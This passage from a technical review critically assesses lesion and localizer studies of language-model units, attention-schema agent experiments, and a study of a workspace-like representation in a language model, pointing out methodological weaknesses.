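Here $\bar{x}$ is the unit's average activity, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of texts, with $S$ for sentences and $N$ for non-words. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on sentences and 2.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Its $t$ is 0.5/0.091, or about 5.5. A unit that averages 30 on sentences and 25 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 20 on both, has ten times the difference but a $t$ of only 2.7. A unit with a small but consistent difference can therefore have a higher $t$ than one with a large but variable difference.

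The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$ (1,310 units in a model of this size) and called them the model's language network. Selecting a fixed percentage always produces a network, even in a model without any specialised units, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from later tests of those units.

### Removing the language units

In ten of the models, AlKhamissi and colleagues set the most selective 0.125% to 1% of units to zero. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest, with three draws per model. They tested the models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. Averaged over the ten models and three tests, the intact models scored 73%. They scored 61% without the top 0.125% of language units, 45% without the top 1%, and 71% without a random 1%. When asked to continue "The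 quick brown fox", one model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after a lesion to its language units, but finished the sentence normally after a random lesion.

The units also responded somewhat like the brain's language areas. On new material they were most active for sentences, and more active for ordinary language than for equations or code. Small sets of language units predicted brain recordings from the language areas better than random sets did, but when the sets contained 1% of the units, the difference was not reliable in either of the two recording datasets.

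In people, the case for a separate language system depends on other abilities surviving damage to it. This experiment could not provide such evidence because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails any task put to it in words.

### Units that everything depends on

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a different explanation of the collapse. Some units in a language model have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin the model. A localizer that compares activity sizes may select these outliers, and setting them to zero would be disastrous for any task. On this account, the experiment found units that the whole model needs rather than units specialised for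 language.

Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for not checking that its lesion harmed language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues' main result has the same gap, since they tested the language lesions only with language tests.

The part of the objection about selection is weaker than it first appears, because multiplying all of a unit's activity by 20 also multiplies its standard deviation by 20. This leaves $t$ unchanged, so a unit can't get into the top 1% just by being large. But an outlier that also responds reliably more to sentences would get in, and the published scores are weak evidence that a few units matter enormously. In the model Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the score by less than one point, while removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. This would be expected if one of the larger random draws had included such a unit. The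 random sets were also an imperfect control because they were spread over the whole model, while the language units clustered in certain layers.

Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks were "formal", such as choosing between "is" and "are", and five were "functional", such as recalling a capital city. If the models had one language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should have shared many parts, but they shared few. The median overlap between two formal circuits, measured as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in either, was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit.

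The researchers then tested how much of one task's performance another task's circuit could restore when the rest of the model carried activity from a misleading input. The median was 11% between two formal tasks, 14% between two functional tasks, and 1% to 5% between a formal task and a functional one. This is some evidence that the two groups use different mechanisms, but even within a group most of the performance was not restored.

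### Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

A localizer ranks so many units that some will rank highly by luck. Suppose that none of the 131,072 units prefers sentences. Chance would still scatter their $t$ values around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The top 1% would have values above 2.3, with an average of about 2.7. A researcher who plotted the responses of these 1,310 units to the same texts would see what looked convincingly like a language network. On new texts, their average $t$ value would fall to about zero. Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping".

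Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single feed-forward units that respond to one concept, such as a particular city. In a representative model, the best units' responses to the concept and to other material differed by about 6 standard deviations on the texts used to find the units, but by only about 2 on new texts. For several concepts, the difference fell below the level they got from made-up concepts.

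Fresh data does not correct a ranking that favours one kind of unit. Wu and colleagues also looked for units that respond to the size of numbers. When they ranked units by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number. When they used a ranking that allowed curves, they found units in every model that respond most to a middle value, as number neurons in animals do. A researcher who used only the straight-line ranking could wrongly conclude that language models lack such units.

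Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used different sentences to select units and to test them. They studied seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two versions, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed random units.

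The models differed widely around this average. The drop was 20.91% in a Gemma model and 12.72% in Mistral, but it averaged under 4% in the other five models and was only 0.76% in DeepSeek. The localizer is therefore useful for the first two models, but it is a poor basis for general claims about how language models handle grammar.

Two of their checks bear on the outlier objection. First, the researchers replaced the units' activity with its average instead of zero, and the drops were again larger than for random units. An outlier keeps its usual large value under this kind of ablation, so the damage can't all come from removing a constant. Second, they divided grammatical sentences arbitrarily into two groups and ran the localizer on the contrast between them. If the localizer just picked units with unusually large or variable activity, it should have picked the same ones from each half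 of the data. The two sets overlapped by only 1.03%, compared with 63% to 95% for real phenomena.

Units for one kind of agreement, such as "the key is", overlapped with units for other kinds, such as "these keys", about two to four times as much as with units for unrelated rules. Other categories that linguists use, including quantifiers, corresponded to almost no shared units. The researchers could therefore test which grammatical categories describe the models' organisation instead of assuming them.

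### Localizers for mathematics and social reasoning

Brain researchers also compare hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond more strongly to difficult tasks of many kinds. To find the areas for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), they compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated pictures or text. In a false-belief story, someone moves a man's keys while he is out, and the question is where he will look for them. In a comparison story, a printed timetable no longer matches the buses, so the reader has to reason about outdated information but not about anyone's beliefs.

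AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both contrasts on ten models. Removing the chosen units had the predicted effect in three models for mathematics and in four for theory of mind. Some of the drops were misleading. For example, Phi-3.5-Mini got 51% of the false-belief questions right when intact and 18% after losing its theory-of-mind units, but it also got 18% after losing random units. Its score on questions about correct beliefs rose from 86% to over 96% after either lesion. The lesioned model had probably started to give the object's real location nearly every time, whatever the character knew.

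Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment with larger models and more tests. They used 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion weights. They compared the effect of removing the top 1% of units with that of removing random units, drawn 15 times, and that of removing the units least active during the task. Removing the top units reduced performance no more than removing random ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than either. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer reduced performance more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

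The theory-of-mind localizer had only ten stories of each kind. That is enough for brain scans, where researchers average over large areas and know roughly where to look, but very few for ranking 100,000 units. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, therefore wrote 1,400 new items with the help of a language model, in four sets based on published brain experiments. They tested 20 models to find out whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony.

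They kept only units whose preference was statistically significant, up to 1% of the model. They repeated the selection ten times, holding back a different tenth of the items each time. For most localizers, the chosen units still showed the preference on the held-back items in at least eight of the ten runs. As a control, they lesioned an equal number of units with the weakest preference. They also tested the lesioned models on BLiMP and another language test that requires little social reasoning, a contrast that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not use for their language units.

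Removing the theory-of-mind units impaired both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the control lesion, which removed units with no preference. On the scale of the statistical model, the lesion lowered accuracy by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than the control lesion did. About three-quarters of each effect therefore also appeared after the control lesion. Only three of the eight localizers reliably beat their controls.

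The results on unrelated language tests were ambiguous. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable drop, as they had predicted, but the likely range for the drop was −0.10 to 0.35, which includes effects larger than the one on theory of mind. Their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability was not supported. The lesions also impaired the models' ability to track which object is where, about as much as they impaired social reasoning. Since false-belief stories often involve objects that change places, the units may be tracking objects, which is a simpler task than social reasoning.

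The study still set units to zero, so it does not fully answer the outlier objection. The control units with the weakest preference may also be more or less active than the chosen ones. A better control would match each chosen unit with one from the same layer that is just as active but has no preference.

### Why a unit that responds may not matter

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units in their image networks were often no more important than others. A localizer can also pick unimportant units.

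Disabling a selective unit may have little effect if other units are redundant with it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes grammatical words such as "of" from content words such as "key". Disabling it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions because many other units carried the same distinction. The paper recommends removing the direction that these units share. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between selectivity and effect when they forced the single units most selective for a concept to be active. The model's output got worse but did not turn towards the concept, whereas adding a direction spread over many units did steer it.

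The two conditions in a localizer may also differ in more ways than the researcher intended. AlKhamissi and colleagues made their hard arithmetic problems from numbers between 100 and 200 and their easy ones from numbers up to 20. This localizer would select a unit that responds to three-digit numbers, even if the unit did no arithmetic. More varied items would help, since to be selected a unit would then have to respond to whatever the hard problems have in common.

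A unit can also matter to a model without responding differently to the two conditions. The subtraction cancels out any unit that the model needs equally for sentences and non-words, and a contrast between capitals would barely detect the 12 units that supplied a constant in Yavuz's capital-city questions.

Finally, a selective unit may matter for something other than the class it prefers. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work on image networks in which removing a unit that preferred one class lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the preferred one. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, so total accuracy hardly changed. When researchers measured the worst-affected class instead, they found a relationship between selectivity and importance, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22. Some highly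 selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues expected that removing units might have larger effects for phenomena whose units were more consistent, but they found no significant relationship between consistency and effect size.

### Choosing units by their estimated effect

Researchers can avoid this mismatch by ranking units by their influence on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did so with attribution patching, which estimates what would happen to the answer if a unit took the value it has on a slightly different question:

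$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \times g$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activity on the original question, $a'$ is its activity on the altered one, and $g$ is how fast the margin between the two answers changes as the unit's activity increases. Suppose a unit's activity is 2 for "86 + 15" and 5 for "86 + 16", and the margin falls by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in activity. The estimated effect is (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2. An outlier with the same large activity on both questions gets an estimate of zero, so this method leaves out most of the units that worried Hanna and colleagues.

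Han and colleagues applied it to 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain. For each task they took the top 0.1% of feed-forward units, replaced each unit's activity with its value on the altered question, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Domain of the removed units | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
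|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all tasks, the drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The researchers report similar results whether they set the units to their average or to zero. After a language lesion, the models made grammatical errors but could still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues had not been able to produce this pattern, probably because their lesion removed so much that the models could no longer read the questions. The newer lesion results are the best evidence so far that separate groups of units in a language model support different abilities.

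This is weaker evidence for a small number of brain-like modules. The top units for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% across domains, so most of a task's important units were not shared with other tasks in its domain. Closely related tasks, such as the same arithmetic in different formats, also raise the within-domain average. Hanna and colleagues found little extra overlap among formal tasks, but they studied smaller models and much larger circuits, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

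Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could produce shared units without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. They also found that overlap in units carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts. These controls are reasonable, but a model that fails the tasks may lack the reasoning domains simply because it has no stable way of answering.

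Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, since brains and language models developed it through such different processes. They argue that saving energy, one proposed reason for specialisation in brains, can't be the reason in models, because nothing in training penalises a model for having many active units. That seems right, but the wider claim is harder to support because all six models learned from human text, and they may have picked up the division between grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning from the way people write about them. Networks trained without human text would be a better test.

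## Agents trained with and without a mechanism proposed for brains

The localizer studies start with a trained network and search it for parts like those of a brain. Some researchers instead take a mechanism from a theory about brains, build it into an artificial agent, and compare that agent with one that lacks it.

Researchers can find out whether a mechanism proposed for brains helps an agent learn by training one agent with it and another without it. To find out whether a trained agent relies on the mechanism, they remove it after training and test the same agent again, which is an ordinary lesion study. The first experiment is impossible in people, because nobody can raise the same person both with and without the mechanism.

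Deleting a mechanism from a trained agent and training an agent without it can give opposite answers about whether the mechanism is needed. Suppose an agent with a built-in map scores 10 in a maze, and its score falls to 2 when researchers delete the map. This agent relies on the map, but an agent trained without one might score 9 by learning landmarks, which would show that the maze doesn't require a map. In other cases, deleting the map might do no harm because the agent has already learned the route, while an agent trained without a map never learns it.

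### The attention schema theory

Several of these experiments test the attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed since 2011. In this theory, attention is the brain's selection of a few signals for deeper processing. The theory holds that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of attention, the attention schema, which represents where attention is now and predicts where it can go next and what it will do there. Graziano compares this to the body schema, the brain's internal description of the body, without which people can hardly control their movements. Control engineers have a similar principle that a good controller contains a model of what it controls.

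The theory is also meant to explain why people say they are conscious. In *The attention schema theory*, Webb and Graziano (2015) propose that a stimulus is attended when it wins the competition for the brain's resources, but that a person can report being aware of it only if the brain also models its own attention. This model leaves out the neurons and the mechanism, so it depicts attention as something mysterious and non-physical, which people call awareness. The agent experiments test the claim about control, and later a claim about social behaviour, but not this explanation of awareness.

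### Paddle and ball

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to play a game of catch on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. The ball is one black pixel that falls from the top row to the bottom in ten steps and changes direction at an unpredictable point. Outside a spotlight of 3 by 3 pixels, the background pixels turn black or grey at random at each step, so the ball is almost impossible to see there. The agent can move the spotlight one pixel in any direction at each step and can also move a paddle along the bottom row.

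The agent's input includes a second grid of the same size, called the attention schema, which shows a black square wherever the spotlight currently is. This grid contains no information about the ball.

The agent gains half a point for each step the spotlight contains the ball and loses half a point for each step it doesn't, so perfect tracking earns 5 points. It gains 2 points for catching the ball and loses 2 for missing it. After 150,000 training games, the agent earned about 3.5 points per game for tracking and 0.8 for catching, which means it kept the ball in the spotlight on about 85% of steps and caught it in about 70% of games.

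When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the schema grid in the trained agent, the agent became much worse at both tracking and catching. They also trained new agents with the grid blank from the start, and these reached only about 0.4 points for tracking, which means the ball was in the spotlight on about 54% of steps.

Wilterson and Graziano point out that the agents without a schema did have the information they needed in the first grid, because the spotlight is the only clean patch in a field of noise. But the clean patch is hard to find. Nine noisy pixels contain at most one black pixel in 10 of their 512 equally likely patterns, or about 2% of the time. The spotlight can be in 64 places, so in a single frame about one other patch will look just as clean. The agent kept all the earlier frames of a game in memory and could have used them to rule out the false patches, but a network with three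 layers of 200 units apparently didn't learn to do so.

The lesion result is harder to interpret than the training result. The agent had seen a black square in the schema grid at every step of its training, and a blank grid is the kind of unfamiliar input that makes zero ablation unreliable. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unfamiliarity itself. Agents trained with a blank grid don't have this problem.

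The experiment supports a fairly modest conclusion. Wilterson and Graziano gave a small network a schema, a noise-free copy of a quantity it needed and would otherwise have had to work out, and the network did better. They acknowledge that more training or a larger network might have made the schema unnecessary. Their claim is only that a schema makes control much easier, and for this network they are clearly right.

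### Agents that have to cooperate

The theory also predicts that, if people use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's, an agent with an attention schema should coordinate better with others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with teams of agents that used transformer-style attention to select from what they could see. The paper compared five ways of combining attention with a recurrent module, which carries information from step to step.

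The first design has attention and no module. In the second, the module processes the input before attention does, and in the third, attention comes first. In the fourth, the two work side by side. The fifth design is the attention schema, in which the module learns to predict the output of attention by reducing the error

$$(h' - h)^2$$

where $h$ is the actual output and $h'$ is the prediction. The module also controls a set of switches that turn individual attention scores on or off.

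In one game, the agents had to keep away from randomly moving ghosts, and in the other, two agents had to clean a maze as fast as possible. The schema design did best in both, but Liu and colleagues, who used ten seeds, call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". They also tried variants of the schema design, and one of the two best applied the switches to the attention scores, as the theory proposes. The other based its actions on the module's prediction of attention and, according to Liu and colleagues, didn't control attention at all. The benefit may therefore come from learning to predict attention rather than controlling it.

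The experiments don't show whether any agent modelled its partners' attention, because the researchers compared only rewards. An agent that was simply better at running away from ghosts would also have raised its team's score.

### Whether an agent builds a schema for itself

Wilterson and Graziano built the schema into their agent, so they couldn't show that a learning system would develop one. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024), Piefke, Doerig and colleagues changed the game so that the black square in the second grid no longer followed the spotlight. The square started at the spotlight's position, but the agent then moved it separately and could use it for any purpose or ignore it.

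The agent learned to play almost perfectly. Piefke and colleagues then compared it with versions that had lost the square in different ways and with an agent whose square was fixed to the spotlight, as in the original study.

| Agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square's moves randomised | 0.93 | −0.03 |
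| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with the square fixed to the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

Removing the square from the trained agent harmed tracking slightly more than never providing one. Piefke and colleagues consider randomising the square a better control than removing it, because the agent never learned to work without one. Randomising is also milder because the square still starts at the spotlight and moves down one row at each step, so it roughly indicates where the spotlight is.

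To test whether the square served as an attention schema, the researchers trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. But it was also right 40% of the time when the square moved at random, so the agent's learning accounts for only 21 of the 61 percentage points. The rest comes from the rules the researchers set for the square. The square's position also added useful information to the ball grid. A network given the grid alone found the spotlight 60% of the time, and one given both found it 81% of the time.

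The square didn't copy the spotlight's movements exactly, but the agent did as well as the one with an exact copy. Piefke and colleagues conclude that a schema only needs to supply hints that complement what the agent can already see.

They also varied the noise. Randomising the square hurt the agent's play most when each pixel had a 50% chance of being black, and less when the chance was higher or lower. With no noise, the ball is visible everywhere. If every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight stands out and the agent doesn't need a schema to find it. In that last case, the square still followed the spotlight better than chance, but randomising it hardly affected the agent's play. A researcher who only decoded the spotlight's position from the square would have concluded that the agent had a schema, but missed that the schema was almost useless.

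Piefke and colleagues say that an attention schema "naturally emerges" when attention is important and hard to track. This seems too strong, since they gave the agent a square of exactly the right size and position, and it only had to learn how to move it. They also trained just one agent for each noise level. They had removed the memory that Wilterson and Graziano's agent had, so the square was one of the few things that could carry information from one step to the next. They acknowledge that an agent with a memory might not have needed it. The dependence on noise is the more useful result, because it identifies conditions under which the theory should and shouldn't apply.

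### Judging another network's attention

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether a network with a schema is better at modelling another network's attention, which Liu and colleagues had not tested directly. They used small image transformers, while accepting that transformer attention works very differently from attention in the brain. They gave only some of the networks Liu and colleagues' schema, with its recurrent module, prediction task and switches.

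In the first experiment, a "sender" network classified pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks, and the researchers saved its attention scores and made a shuffled copy. They then trained only the last layers of a "receiver" network, which had already learned to classify pictures of other things, to tell the intact scores from the shuffled ones. People can do a similar task, judging whether a moving spotlight follows someone's real eye movements or the same positions in a random order.

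Senders and receivers could each have a schema or not, which gives four combinations. Guessing would score 50%, and each figure is the average of 27 measurements.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without a schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Averaged over receivers, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. A schema in the receiver raised it by about 6 points on average, but this was 10 points when the sender also had one and 2 points when it didn't. Farrell and colleagues report the sizes of these effects as partial eta squared:

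$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in accuracy associated with a given factor, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that none of the factors explains. The value was 0.57 for the sender, 0.09 for the receiver and 0.05 for their interaction. All three effects were statistically significant, though the interaction was only just so (p = 0.027).

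Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes simpler and more regular, and therefore easier for others to recognise. They point to earlier work in which networks trained to predict their own internal activity became simpler.

The large sender effect has another possible explanation. The researchers saved the raw attention scores of networks without a schema, but for networks with one, they first multiplied the scores by the output of the switches, which set some scores to exactly zero. If the switches tend to turn off the same parts of the picture throughout, the intact scores would contain whole stripes of zeros. Shuffling would scatter these zeros, so a receiver could tell the intact copy from the shuffled one by looking for stripes, without modelling attention at all. The raw scores have no such zeros, so they would not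 provide this cue.

Farrell and colleagues define the schema to include the switches, so this doesn't make the result wrong. But we can't separate the effect of self-prediction from that of the switches. It would help to save the schema networks' scores before the switches act on them, or to test a network that has the switches but no prediction task.

The second experiment controlled for complexity. A schema adds layers, and a network with more layers might be better at learning any second task. The researchers therefore retrained the picture-classifying networks on a different pair of pictures instead of on attention scores, and found no significant difference between networks with and without a schema (p = 0.46). But the test had a statistical power of only 0.11, so it would have detected a true difference of the observed size about one time in nine. The result is therefore weak evidence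 that complexity makes no difference. The experiment also tested only what a network can learn as a receiver, not how the switches affect the sender's data.

In the third experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, each network chose some pixels without knowing what the other would choose, and both received the reward

$$R = \frac{0.5\,n_{\text{new}}}{1 + 1.7\,n_{\text{overlap}}}$$

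where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of newly coloured pixels and $n_{\text{overlap}}$ the number that both networks chose. If a pair colours 20 new pixels with no overlap, it earns 10. A single overlapping pixel reduces this to about 3.7.

Over 15 repetitions, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs without a schema earned 1.76. The average overlap was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels respectively. This experiment doesn't use saved attention scores, so it is independent evidence that the module, switches and prediction task together help. The differences are much smaller than in the first experiment.

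In mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the schema made that network easier to predict. But a network whose partner colours very little can safely colour a lot even if it can't predict the partner's choices. Pairing a network with a partner that colours equally few pixels at random could distinguish between the two explanations.

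### Lesions in agents built to fit theories of consciousness

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built agents around three other theories. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the capacity to integrate information.

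The agents moved around a small grid world and learned by imitating a program that made the right moves. One design had a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. Another added a self-model, which compressed the workspace's contents and other internal signals into a summary. Phua trained 20 agents from different seeds for each main comparison, but only five for some follow-up tests. Phua also stresses that none of the agents is conscious.

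In the first experiment, agents had to report which of two cues they had seen and then bet on whether they were right. Phua measured the quality of the bets as the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Phua then lesioned the same trained agents by setting the self-model's output to zero. Accuracy barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, but bet quality fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they can't see.

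The network's wiring made most of this result inevitable. The part that produced the confidence rating received input only from the self-model, while the part that chose the answer received input directly from the workspace. Setting the self-model to zero therefore had to make the confidence rating nearly constant, and it stayed at about 0.54. The experiment does show that the agent can learn to judge its own answers well when trained to, but not that doing so requires a self-model. To test that, Phua would have had to train agents whose confidence rating could also draw on other parts of the network.

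The self-model lesion impaired confidence but not accuracy, and the workspace lesion impaired both. This is a single dissociation, though Phua calls it a double dissociation.

In the second experiment, the agent had to remember two cues and report both. Phua again made the workspace the only route by which the cues could reach the agent's actions, so removing all four slots was bound to ruin performance, and without them the agents never reported both cues correctly. They reported both correctly 99.5% of the time with all four slots and 28.1% of the time with two. Phua compares the two-slot result to the limits of human working memory.

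That comparison is doubtful, because there were only two cues to hold. Phua reduced the capacity after training, so the agents had learned to store and read information with four slots and suddenly had two. An agent that trained with two slots from the start might have learned to use one for each cue. In a smaller test with five seeds, a decoder could read the stimulus from the agents' internal activity about equally well whether a quarter or all of the capacity remained. This suggests that the difficulty may lie in using the information that is left rather than in storing it. (The paper gives the size of the difference between four and two slots as 9.70 standard deviations in one place and 1.65 in another, and the reported averages and spreads fit the first.)

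The third experiment added random noise to the workspace. Agents with only a workspace fell to 75% accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.04, on a scale where normal activity has a standard deviation of 1. Agents that also had a self-model stayed above 75% even at 0.5. They were just as robust in a control condition with the self-model switched off, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the effect of the extra training objective on the rest of the network. From a lesion study alone, one would have concluded that the self-model contributes nothing to robustness, and from a comparison of agents trained with and without it, that it provides the whole benefit.

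Phua also tried a measure of consciousness from medicine. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. Responses are more complex in awake people than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Phua's version sent a pulse of noise into the agent and measured how hard it was to compress the record of what followed. The workspace agents had the simplest responses, with a score of 0.33 compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for two agents without a workspace. On a naive reading of integrated information theory, they should have had the most complex responses because they were the most integrated.

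Phua's explanation is that a shared workspace makes many parts of the network do similar things, which makes the record easier to compress, while an agent thrown off course may produce complex but meaningless activity. This is plausible. Reporting the failed prediction in full makes the paper more credible. The failed prediction also shows that a measure that works in human brains can mean something quite different in an artificial network.

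### A workspace that nobody built

In all these experiments, the researchers built in at least part of the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for signs of a global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model that was not designed with one.

They started from the idea that people can talk about what is in their workspace. They therefore searched the model's running sum for patterns that make it more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

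$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much the final running sum at position $t'$ changes when the running sum at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual scoring step gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say.

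The averaging matters because a pattern can affect a word in only one text. Suppose a pattern raises the score of "France" by 2 in every text, but raises the score of "Paris" by 3 only in the one text in ten that asks about a capital. The averages are 2 for "France" and 0.3 for "Paris", so the method would link the pattern with "France". Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

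The researchers then tested whether the J-space had other properties of a workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, describes several of these tests. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. When the model was reading a Spanish text and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, it said that the text was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

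This method has an advantage over the searches for aphasia-like lesions because Gurnee and colleagues chose patterns the model could put into words, then tested them for other properties. Still, a pattern that makes the model more likely to say a word in many contexts will probably affect its answers in many contexts, so some of the flexibility follows from how they chose the patterns. The Spanish example is better evidence because the swap changed what the model said about the language without changing the language it wrote in.

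Both interventions are lesions or swaps in a finished model, so they show what this model relies on. Dehaene and Naccache go further and say that the workspace appeared in training "precisely because it is functionally useful for flexible planning". Supporting that claim about learning would require a comparison with models trained without a workspace. Nobody has made such a comparison, and it isn't obvious how one could.

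One of the experiments links training with a lesion. Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Suppressing these patterns undid most of the improvement, so what the model had learned to say about its reasoning had apparently become part of that reasoning.

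The resemblance to a brain is limited, and neither group claims otherwise. In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity across much of the brain, which neuroscientists call ignition. The original analysis didn't establish anything similar in the model. Later analyses found something closer to ignition: ambiguous input remained ambiguous in the early layers, then settled abruptly on one reading in the J-space. The J-space held about 25 words at once, far more than the three or four items of human working memory, although the words seemed to express only about six separate ideas. The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep activity going, whereas a transformer passes its activity forward through the layers once for each piece of text. And the J-space has no units of its own, because its patterns are spread over the same units as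 everything else.

### From an agent to a brain

Wilterson and Graziano reason that an attention schema greatly helped their agent, that evolution would have favoured such a benefit, and that the brain therefore has an attention schema. The agent's improvement is good evidence that a schema can do the job the theory gives it. The second step assumes that the brain's problem resembles the agent's, and Piefke and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on how hard it is to tell where attention is. They note that attention in the brain suppresses activity outside the spotlight, which might make the spotlight easier to find and a schema less useful. Striking objects elsewhere in view might have the opposite effect. The last step also needs evidence that the brain didn't solve the problem another way, which experiments on agents can't provide.

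Evidence about people has to come from experiments on people, and Wilterson and Graziano cite some in which a stimulus drew volunteers' attention even though they weren't aware of it. The volunteers couldn't keep their attention on the stimulus, or suppress it when it was a distraction. These results fit the theory, in which awareness depends on the schema and control of attention suffers without the schema. They would also fit a theory in which weak signals produce neither awareness nor control.

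A mechanism's failure in an agent can count against a theory, but it must be interpreted carefully. Phua argues that a mechanism that doesn't have the predicted effects even in a simple artificial system is unlikely to be the right account of the brain. Yet when the complexity measure gave the opposite of the predicted result, Phua blamed the transfer of the measure rather than the theory. That was probably right, but it means Phua's argument needs an independent check that the agent includes whatever the mechanism needs to work.

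Piefke and colleagues use their agents to make a prediction that researchers can test in people. If an attention schema needs to contain only hints about where attention is, and if awareness draws on the schema, then people's awareness of their own attention should also be incomplete. An experimenter could make it easier or harder for volunteers to tell where their attention is, and check whether those who have the most trouble also rely most on awareness to control it.

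## Testing the same network under several conditions

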